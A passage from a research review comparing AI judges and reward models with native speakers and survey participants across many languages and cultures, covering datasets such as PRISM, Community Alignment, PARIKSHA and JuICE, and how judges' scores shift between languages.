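Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses together, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. The models could evidently write such responses but rarely did so by default. Nearly half the sets still had no survival-oriented option.

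### What this means for PRISM

To test whether the missing options matter, the researchers took PRISM's opening messages and had the GPT-4o judge choose between responses as if it held a particular value. They then trained Llama models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, the trained models did better about 70–90% of the time. The same judge chose the training examples and graded the results, but it did both for every set of responses, so its biases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

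The criticism concerns the responses that participants were offered, not the participants themselves. PRISM's ratings still show which of those responses people liked, and a model can learn from them. In *PRISM-X*, returning participants compared models without knowing which was which. They chose a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings 28.5% of the time, one also adapted to their own ratings 31.8% of the time, and the untrained version 22.0% of the time. The small gain from adapting to the individual suggests that much of what the models learned was common to most participants. This fits the criticism, because ratings of a set with few traditional responses would mostly reflect tastes that people share.

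The Community Alignment dataset uses the new sampling method. It comes from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people who answered the survey. In the first turn of each conversation, the annotators chose among four responses, of which three were negatively correlated and one was ordinary.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
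| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People per opening message | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 messages |

The last row may matter most for checking a judge. With ratings from ten people per message instead of one, researchers can see whether a person who disagrees with the judge is typical or unusual.

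The response options in Community Alignment came from a language model, and the model's version of a traditional response may be a caricature. An annotator in Brazil can choose the least bad option but can't show what someone there would have written instead, as the residents who supplied answers for *BLEnD* could. The annotators' explanations, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, partly make up for this. The dataset covers only English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so it doesn't help with languages that have little text online.

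### How well AI judges predict preferences

*PRISM-X* directly tests an AI judge against people from many countries. GPT-4o played the part of each returning participant, using that person's background, values and wishes for AI behaviour. In the easier version, it read the four conversations the person had held with four models and ranked them.

GPT-4o's overall scores for the four models closely matched the human ones, with a correlation of 0.99, although a high correlation means less with only four models, and it put the top two in the wrong order. It was much worse at predicting individual preferences. It picked the person's favourite conversation 40.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. People were not perfectly consistent either, since the conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. If that figure is treated as the ceiling, GPT-4o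 got about a third of the way there from guessing. When it had to hold the conversations itself before ranking them, it picked the favourite only 32.3% of the time.

Some of GPT-4o's errors had nothing to do with values. It ranked the first conversation on the page best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%, whereas people only slightly favored the last. A newer model with better instructions might do better, but the gap between predicting a group's preferences and predicting an individual's has also been found elsewhere.

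In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to contested requests. A model had written three of the four to reflect different opinions, much as in negatively correlated sampling. The participants also wrote and rated criteria for each request, such as "Give a factual reply only". *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to score new responses. The scores matched an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%.

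This is partly arithmetic, because averaging cancels out differences between people. A judge can therefore track the average closely and still serve particular people or groups badly, so researchers need to look at the groups separately.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with people's answers in PRISM and a set of US opinion polls. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the percentages of each group that chose those answers. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so the choice of model mattered a lot. But when the groups were ranked by how well a model matched them, the order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the US polls. Adding a second reward model would therefore do little for the groups that the first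 one matches poorly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

The most direct way to represent a country's preferences would be to train a reward model for that country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with PRISM, holding back 15% of each country's participants for testing. Countries outside the US and the UK average 27 participants, which leaves about four for testing, too few to show that a model represents anyone else in the country.

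### Telling a judge to answer as someone else

A cheaper idea is to tell the judge whose view to take. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by having 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The human ratings it used come from datasets other than PRISM, and its groups are defined by gender, age, race and education, not by country.

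They compared the whole spread of ratings, for a good reason. In one example, four men rated a comment's offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. A judge that answered 2.5 would match both averages and miss that the women were split. The measure Occhipinti and colleagues used is

$$s = 1 - \frac{D}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of points on the scale and $D$ is the average distance one would have to move the ratings to turn one pattern into the other. Here the ratings have to move by one point on average, so $s$ is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, even though the averages are identical.

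The judges came closest to white and college-educated annotators when they were not told whose view to take. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black annotators was small, at 0.047, but it appeared in most of the models. Asking a judge to answer as a member of a particular group tended to bring it closer to majority groups and move it further from minority ones, most strongly on offensiveness. Elle likewise found that describing a group to a reward model did not reliably bring it closer to that group. A developer who adds "answer as a Black woman" to a prompt may get a stereotype, and would need ratings from Black women to check whether it is one.

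### Errors, values and tastes

When a person and an AI judge disagree, it helps to ask whether they would still disagree if both had the facts. A judge that wrongly accepts *seblak* has made an error that a resident could correct. Two people who disagree about childcare, however, may know the same facts and differ only in their values.

Many disagreements are about neither facts nor values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. People clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why, allowing more than one cause for each:

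| Possible cause | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and people differed over which was better. Sorting disagreements by cause takes judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). But errors played a part in at most about a quarter of the disagreements, so a mismatch between human ratings and an AI judge's doesn't always mean the judge missed something.

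The reward models in this study did not register that people were split. Such models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When people split evenly between two responses, the two scores should be equal, giving each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Instead, the models tended to favour one response about as strongly as they did when everyone agreed. AI judges also kept picking a winner, and they marked down responding models that asked what an unclear request meant, even where people disagreed about whether asking for clarification was the better response.

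People can also prefer responses that aren't good for them. In *PRISM-X*, people gave higher ratings to responses that flattered them or agreed too readily, even after the researchers controlled for length. Each extra point of flattery on a 10-point scale was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports almost no such effect in Community Alignment. In the English part of that dataset, people chose the more agreeable response in 16.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 15.7%, and the remaining pairs showed no difference in agreeableness. This may be because the responses on offer differed in values and were mostly about equally agreeable. A judge that doesn't reward flattery will disagree with some people's ratings, and that disagreement may be correct.

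Country averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. *CuBEs* (2026) had annotators from 12 cultures judge AI behaviour in conversations, and agreement within a culture was close to chance in India (kappa 0.13) and France (0.10). Careless work or vague questions could also produce such low figures, but the figures give little reason to speak of a single "Indian view". *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had people from five African communities rate how well AI-written stories fitted their culture, and found good agreement among Hausa raters (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poor agreement among Xichangana raters (0.33). AI judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points above the community's average of 24.5. A gap that large looks more like a failing in the judges than a difference in taste, but because the raters disagreed so much, it would help to know the reasons for their ratings.

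*CoVal* collected participants' reasons for their preferences. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Both preferences are reasonable, and no short response could fully satisfy both. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each request, and the list for this one omits the Islamic context. They acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants, and they also released the full lists so others can see which criteria were left out.

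Even a clear majority preference doesn't settle how a judge should rank responses. In OpenAI's survey, a GPT-5 judge ranked responses by the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some rules in response and kept others, partly because people who rate single responses don't have to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. Where the judge applied a rule correctly and people disliked the result, they disagreed with the rule itself, and retraining the judge to match their ratings would change the policy without anyone deciding to change it.

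AI judges could at least recognise when people are likely to disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's rating instead of the majority's, and had them predict a range of scores for each response rather than a single score. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator could use a model like this to send contested responses to people from the groups concerned, and use the AI judge for the rest.

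## AI judges and native speakers marking the same text

Preference ratings show which response people like better, but not what was wrong with the other one. To find out what an AI judge misses, researchers can give it and a group of native speakers the same text and instructions, then compare their marks. Microsoft researchers did this in two large projects in 2023 and 2024, and in both, GPT-4 gave more generous marks than the people did. For the 2026 dataset *JuICE*, native speakers and AI judges were asked to highlight the exact words that were wrong. Every AI judge tested missed more than half of the errors that people had found, but the judges also found a great many errors that people had overlooked.

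### GPT-4's generous scores

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with human raters in nine languages, including English, Spanish, Japanese and Czech. The texts came from a writing application that also ran on GPT-4. It wrote a page from a short prompt, filled the gap between two passages, or summarised a document. Three people rated each of about 7,400 texts, and GPT-4 then rated the same texts. The raters gave each text 0, 1 or 2 for how natural the language sounded, how good the content was and how well the text followed the instructions. They also marked offensive content and invented facts.

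GPT-4's agreement with the human majority looked high. In English, its F1, averaged over the possible scores, was 0.97, compared with 0.98 among people. The gap was wider in Czech (0.82 against 0.89) and widest in Japanese (0.78 against 0.91). It was also smaller for summaries (0.93 against 0.94) than for pages written from a prompt (0.84 against 0.91).

These figures make GPT-4 look better than it is, because people gave most of the texts good marks. GPT-4 came close to giving every text a 2, and a judge that did so would have agreed with people most of the time. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, the human raters disagreed on about 26% of items, and GPT-4 almost never gave these a 0 or a 1. Showing it examples of human ratings made no clear difference. More detailed instructions may have lowered its marks slightly, but they also slightly reduced its agreement with people.

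Hada and colleagues also shuffled 10% of the words in some texts and asked GPT-4 again whether the language sounded right. For pages written from a prompt in Chinese or Japanese, its scores did not drop. The researchers suggest that word order in these languages may be flexible enough to mask the change. Another possibility is that the shuffle barely altered the text, since neither language puts spaces between words. If neither explanation holds, GPT-4's scores hardly reflected fluency in those languages.

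The easiest way to avoid overrating an AI judge is to test it on texts of mixed quality. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, took equal numbers of items from four bands of the judges' scores, so that bad translations counted as much as good ones. But its three human raters were native English speakers, who scored sentences that models had translated from English into another language and back. They could tell whether the meaning was preserved after translation through Tigrinya or Dzongkha, but not whether a speaker of those languages would find the translation natural.

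### Why pairs worked better than scores

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison, *PARIKSHA*, in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Thirty models answered, though not all in every language.

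The raters were native speakers who worked on their phones for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in every state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. They compared 21,690 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They also scored 2,880 single responses for language, quality and invented content. Three people judged every item, which makes about 90,000 evaluations, and GPT-4 did the same work. The table shows how well they agreed, measured by kappa:

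| | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pairs, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scores, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scores, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other when comparing pairs of answers. Its agreement with them fell well short of that standard when scoring answers, especially for questions about culture. The raters found scoring harder and slower than comparing, partly because they had to search online to check for invented facts. But they agreed with each other only slightly less on scores than on pairs, so the difficulty of scoring can explain only a small part of GPT-4's drop in agreement.

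The judge's generosity probably explains more of it. Suppose a native speaker gives two responses 0 and 1, and the judge gives them 1 and 2. They disagree about both scores but agree about which response is better. A comparison cancels out the judge's generosity, as long as the judge is equally generous to both responses. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave higher scores than people for language and quality. It also missed many invented facts and was worse than people at spotting grammatical mistakes.

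Many of the pairs were also easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4o, which was usually the best, to Llama 2 7B, which produced very poor text in these languages. Agreement can be much lower when the responses are close in quality. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers of eight languages compared the responses of two speech models with those of a baseline. The AI judge, Command A, agreed with the native speakers 75.6% of the time about one model, but only 52.4% of the time about the other, whose responses were about as good as the baseline's. Kappa was 0.19 in both cases, so even most of the 75.6% agreement would be expected by chance.

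Pairwise comparisons also hide failures that both responses share. When people had marked both responses as containing invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while people did so in 53%. A ranking built from these comparisons can therefore show which model is best in Odia without showing whether any model is good enough to use.

The overall rankings agreed better than the individual verdicts. Watts and colleagues compared the human ranking of the models with GPT-4's using Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

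$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The average correlation was 0.76 for rankings based on pairwise comparisons and 0.65 for those based on scores, which means that GPT-4 and the native speakers ordered about 88% and 82% of model pairs the same way. Bengali had the lowest figures, at 0.66 and 0.43. In Telugu, agreement was higher for scores (0.91) than for pairwise comparisons (0.70). With only 12 to 20 models per language, some of this variation is probably chance. GPT-4 also ranked its own responses an average of 1.4 places higher than people did, a bigger rise than it gave any of the other ten models in that comparison.

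### Thick and thin errors

An overall score doesn't show which errors the judge noticed. For *JuICE*, researchers at the Korean university KAIST, Google and Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia asked people and AI judges to mark each error in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B first wrote stories, ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. They wrote in English and in each country's main language, which gave seven combinations with 150 responses each, or 1,050 in all. Another model corrected the grammar so that small slips would not crowd out everything else. The marking then had four steps:

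1. Two of the 44 native speakers independently read each response, highlighted anything culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why.
2. Two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same.
3. The people checked the marks. If one person had made a mark, the other checked it. If a judge had made it, both people did. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro tidied the explanations, merged duplicates and sorted the errors into categories.

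This left 7,470 errors, or about seven per response. The categories build on anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", which means describing what something means to the people involved as well as what happened. Apart from purely logical errors, which the researchers analysed separately, they are:

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | thin | An Indonesian term for soybeans used for soy milk |
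| Factual error about a culture | thin | A degree course that the named university does not offer |
| Wrong tone or unnatural wording | thick | "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students taking exams |
| Things that don't go together | thick | A pizza cone filled with *capcay*, a wet stir-fry |
| Too broad or too narrow | thick | Islamic study treated as the same thing as religious activities in general |
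| Wrong connotation | thick | Jasmine as a sign of peace |
| Missing context | thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism |

The coffee shop in the Bangladeshi story shows why thick errors are hard to catch. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so a judge has to know that a tea stall would fit the story better. A story that seemed to have a Javanese setting called the scent of jasmine "a harbinger of peace". According to the annotation, a sudden strong smell of jasmine there suggests that a spirit is present, so a scene meant to be calm would come across as eerie. This error is subtler because a judge has to know the association and also notice that it spoils the scene.

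The line between thick and thin errors is blurry. Leaving out Indonesia's six official religions counts as a thick error, even though anyone could look them up. People who sorted a sample of the errors agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.59), and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them about as well (0.56). Small differences between categories therefore don't mean much.

The researchers also tried fact-checking. Software extracted the cultural claims in each response and searched for support online, treating unsupported claims as errors. This reached an F1 of only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. One response correctly defined *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, and the search confirmed the definition. But the response used the word to describe a funeral, as if *han* meant mourning the dead, when it is a much broader historical feeling. Better search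 tools would not fix this, because the definition was already right. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim in a passage that people had marked as wrong.

### What the judges missed

The researchers then gave the finished dataset to a range of AI judges, including newer models than the two that had helped to build it. Judges rarely highlight exactly the same words as people, so a mark counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a known error. If $A$ is the set of words the judge highlighted and $B$ is the set of words in the error, the overlap is

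$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and it had to exceed 0.2. The five best judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

AI judges first identified many of the errors in the dataset, which may give similar models an advantage. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on the errors that people found themselves.

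The judges did worst on thick errors. The six best caught 38–69% of factual errors about a culture, 25–55% of wrong connotations and only 19–31% of cases of missing context. The last figure could be low partly because the judges had to highlight each error, which is hard to do when the error is an omission. But in a second test, where they only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, they still caught just 10–31% of the sentences with missing context.

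Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge finds errors in the second test. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of those with errors. Going by its scores, a judge that passed every sentence would have been right about 82% of the time.

Averaged over 14 judges, F1 was lowest for English responses about the United States (0.21) and highest for Bengali responses about Bangladesh (0.42). This gap doesn't show that AI judges understand Bangladesh better, because the Bengali responses contained many plain mistakes in language, which are easier to spot, while about 70% of the errors that American annotators found were thick. In Korea and Indonesia, where responses covered the same topics in English and the local language, judges caught a larger share of the errors in English. Models built for Korea or Southeast Asia did no better than the general ones.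 On Korean text, for example, EXAONE 4.5 33B from the Korean company LG scored 0.24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48. The regional models were fairly small, though, so a larger one might do better.

Giving the AI judge Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of every error category raised its recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Recall rose more for thick errors than for thin ones, but examples of thin errors alone lowered recall in four of the five thick categories.

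For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the same kind of guidance slightly lowered F1 but raised recall on thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 percentage points. That may be a good trade if a native speaker reviews the judge's marks, because the reviewer can dismiss false alarms but may never see an error that nobody flagged.

### What the people missed

Before the checking step, human annotators made an average of 2.3 marks per response, according to the appendix to *JuICE*. Gemini 3 Pro made 4.9 and GPT-5.1 made 3.3, which comes to about 5,100 and 3,400 marks over the whole dataset. When the annotators checked the marks, they agreed with about 90% of the AI judges' marks and 76% of each other's.

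The researchers do not report how many of the final 7,470 errors only the judges had found, but their other figures allow a rough estimate:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55% of all the errors, or about 4,100. Its precision was 0.46, so it must have made about 8,900 marks.
- On the errors that people had found, it had a recall of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.25. This implies a precision of about 0.17, so about 1,500 of its marks matched an error that people had found.
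- If 1,500 is 46% of the errors that people had found, there were about 3,300 of them.

Only the judges had found the remaining errors, which number more than 4,000 and make up over half of the total. By this estimate, two native speakers working separately found about 45% of the errors between them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found 55%. The comparison favors Gemini because a closely related model helped write the list of errors, but two careful readers still clearly miss many errors.

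Some of the errors people missed were probably minor. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. An annotator looking for cultural problems may not have bothered to mark an awkward preposition. People may also have confirmed some errors because the judge's explanation persuaded them, as GPT-4's verdicts may have done in the 2023 experiment with English questions. An error that people notice only after reading an explanation may still be real, but it would bother fewer readers.

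Errors that nobody found make the judges' precision look too low, because a real error missing from the list counts as a false alarm when a judge marks it. People who checked Gemini 3 Pro's marks directly agreed with about 90% of them, so it is hard to believe that fewer than half of its successor's marks were right. Some probably failed only because they highlighted the wrong words, and others may have been real errors missing from the list. The best F1 of 0.51 therefore probably understates how good the judges are. The recall of at most 0.48 on errors that people found is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the list being complete.

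The rule that everyone had to agree also shaped the list. In the United States, annotators disagreed with about 36% of each other's marks, compared with 13% for Bengali responses. Some of the rejected marks were surely mistakes, but others may have been matters on which local readers differ. Some of the surviving marks are also matters of taste. One is for a football fan holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar. According to the explanation, fans there usually drink beer with fried chicken, though someone might order a soda. The annotators were mostly young and came largely from universities, so older or less educated readers might have marked other things.

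Gemini 3.1 Pro tidied and classified the data and then came first in the test, which could suggest bias. The researchers checked samples of its work by hand. Of 200 rewritten explanations, two contained added details and none contained a factual mistake. All 50 merging decisions in the sample were right. The categories are less certain, but they don't affect the overall F1.

### Where judges do well

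AI judges look much better in other recent comparisons. *CulturalRiddles* had people and AI judges mark models' answers to its riddles, and individual judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.8). But the judges rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that native speakers accepted even though they differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the correct answers that matched it. The judges were much less reliable when they had to know whether another answer also worked than when they could match an answer to the expected one.

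AI judges also do well when the prompt contains most of the information the task requires. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), native speakers rated translations written for a particular audience. Gemini 3 Flash was given the original text and the instructions, and its ratings correlated with theirs at more than 0.86 in French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or more in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better on overall quality, and slightly worse at judging whether the translation suited its audience (0.63 against 0.67).

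Adding a reference translation made almost no difference there. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, tested ten older models in seven languages and found that a reference answer usually even lowered the correlation between the models' scores and human scores. Models may rely too heavily on the reference, as the judges seem to have done with the riddles.

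AI judges also agree with people more when the question is narrow. In *The Culture Within* (2026), judges and people decided whether a response followed a documented cultural norm, and they agreed about 86% of the time (kappa 0.72 to 0.73), though on only 65 responses. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had refused a request to write misinformation or complied. They usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower in Igbo.

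AI judges can also do well on broader judgments about culture. *CultureConverse* (2026) compared 11 of them on conversations set in East and Southeast Asia. The best, GPT-5 mini, came within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time. The study also tested all 165 possible three-judge panels. The best panel reduced the average error only from 0.58 to 0.54 points, and it came within one point of the consensus less often (86.4%).

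These results don't contradict *JuICE*, because a judge can give a story the right overall score without detecting the jasmine. A judge's agreement with humans can also vary by criterion. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and one human annotator score the same 1,238 responses. They agreed closely on language quality (kappa 0.83) but hardly at all on two other criteria (0.11 and 0.10). On those two, the annotator's scores averaged 0.05 and the judge's averaged more than 0.5. They still gave identical scores about 60% of the time, so simple percentage agreement would have hidden most of the problem. Because there was only one annotator, some of the gap could reflect that person's strictness.

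How well an AI judge agrees with native speakers depends on the community as much as on the task. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, GPT-5.5's scores for AI-written stories correlated 0.88 with those of Luo raters but only 0.28 with those of AmaXhosa raters. Raters within each community agreed with each other about equally well (0.60 to 0.63), so noisier human ratings don't explain the difference. A developer who had tested the judge only with Luo speakers would have been far too confident in its scores for the AmaXhosa stories. Most researchers test their judges only in English, according to Doğruöz and colleagues.

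AI judges can also be too strict. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored language lessons in ten African languages, and the native speakers generally gave higher scores. In *The Culture Within*, the judge was stricter in about 86% of the disagreements. Subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's scores to correct for generosity would make these two judges' scores worse.

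Disagreement among human annotators limits how closely any AI judge can match them. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators from five Arab regions rated how culturally appropriate responses were, and their ratings were within one point of each other 74% of the time. On each of the 50 most divisive items, at least one annotator gave a 1 and another gave a 5. Most of these annotators had good reasons for their ratings. They often disagreed about whether a response should take a clear Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly, and a judge cannot match both sides.

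In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators who rated AI-written dialogues agreed only modestly with one another, even on fluency (kappa 0.32), though they commonly complained that the text was too formal or sounded translated from English. The AI judges' scores matched the annotators' imperfectly, and the judges were also inconsistent when the same kind of dialogue was in Finnish or Hungarian.

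Newer judges may do better than those in *JuICE*, which date from May 2026 or earlier, but there is little direct evidence yet. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), three native speakers and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated how well several models handled figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. The speakers and the judge both ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first and GPT-4.1 second, and the judge's average scores were about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. They disagreed about third place, which the speakers gave to Atlas-Chat 27B, a model made for Moroccan Arabic, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge had the correct answers, so this test doesn't show whether it would have understood the expressions by itself. To see whether the newest judges notice the tea stall and the jasmine, researchers would need to run them on long responses without an answer key. The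 responses and annotations would have to be new, because the *JuICE* ones are now public.

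## Tests that change only the language

Finding native speakers to mark new text takes time. Researchers can learn something about a judge with far fewer people by giving it the same content in several languages. If it accepts an answer in German and rejects the same answer in Thai, either the translation changed the answer or the judge treats the two languages differently. Researchers can spot this problem without knowing which verdict was right. However, this kind of test can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes in every language.

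### The same correct answers in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges on five datasets whose items match across languages: questions about a passage, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogues. The datasets cover 25 languages in total, but the dialogues come in only four. The judges were given each item with the dataset's own correct answer, so a perfect judge would pass every answer in every language. They either marked the answer correct or incorrect or graded it from 1 to 5.

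The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating the same model in each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3. The figures in their main results are even lower, averaging about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

These numbers are easy to misread, because all the answers were correct and some judges passed nearly all of them. If a judge passes a share $p$ of the answers, the chance agreement between two languages is $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Rearranging the formula for kappa then gives the actual agreement:

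$$P_o = P_e + \kappa(1 - P_e)$$

Here is the result for three of the yes-or-no tests:

| Judge and task | Correct answers passed | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, questions about a passage | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

An average kappa of 0.3 is a poor guide to how often a user would get a different verdict in another language. GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, yet its verdict on the same summary differed between two languages about one time in five. GPT-3.5's verdict seldom changed, but its kappa was low because its few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages. Llama's verdicts, by contrast, were unstable.

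The judges' verdicts generally matched their English verdicts best in other European languages. For questions about a passage, kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61 in Spanish and German. For maths problems in Telugu, one judge's verdicts matched its English ones no better than chance (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped a little, but giving it a more detailed rubric did not. A majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five yes-or-no tasks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

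### How good results on pairs can hide a shifted scale

Many developers test a judge by showing it pairs of responses and counting how often it prefers the better one. An invented example shows what this can miss. A judge scores three pairs of responses in language A, then scores exact translations of them in language B:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, better response | 5 | 4 |
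| Pair 1, worse response | 3 | 2 |
| Pair 2, better response | 4 | 3 |
| Pair 2, worse response | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 3, better response | 4 | 3 |
| Pair 3, worse response | 3 | 2 |

The judge picks the better response in every pair in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But its average score is 3.5 in language A and 2.5 in language B, so anyone comparing the averages would conclude that the chatbot is worse in language B. With a pass mark of 4, only the three better responses pass in language A, but two of the three better responses fail in language B.

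The shift cancels out when the judge compares two responses in the same language, as GPT-4's lenient scoring does in the Indian-language comparisons, so no number of such pairs would reveal it.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges and four reward models for such shifts in 23 languages. The matched responses came from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which used Google Translate on an English test set and then had people check and filter the results. For the same content, the AI judges' average score was 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. These differences were hard to see from accuracy on pairs, where each evaluator picked the better response 80–91% of the time on average.

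The shift matters most when a developer uses one pass mark for every language. One reward model picked the better response in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but with a single pass mark it passed 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse of two responses accepted the premise. The model ranked it lower in both languages but scored it −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter would have blocked only the English version.

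As a simple correction, the researchers subtracted from each reward model score the difference between that language's average and the overall average. This reduced the average gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured languages from 33 percentage points to 12. Some of the gap remained because scores were also more spread out in some languages than in others.

The correction depends on matched content. With ordinary responses, the average score in Hindi might be low just because the chatbot writes worse in Hindi, and subtracting the difference would hide that.

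### Are judges more generous in languages with less text?

The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl's pages (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The link was weaker for the prompted judges. None of the 23 languages has very little text, though, so these results can't show what would happen in Yoruba or Telugu.

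This seems to contradict earlier work. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores in low-resource languages. The results may differ because the researchers gave their judges different things to score. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, while Zhou, Resck and colleagues based their averages on the worse response in each pair, because scores for the better responses bunched near the top of the scale.

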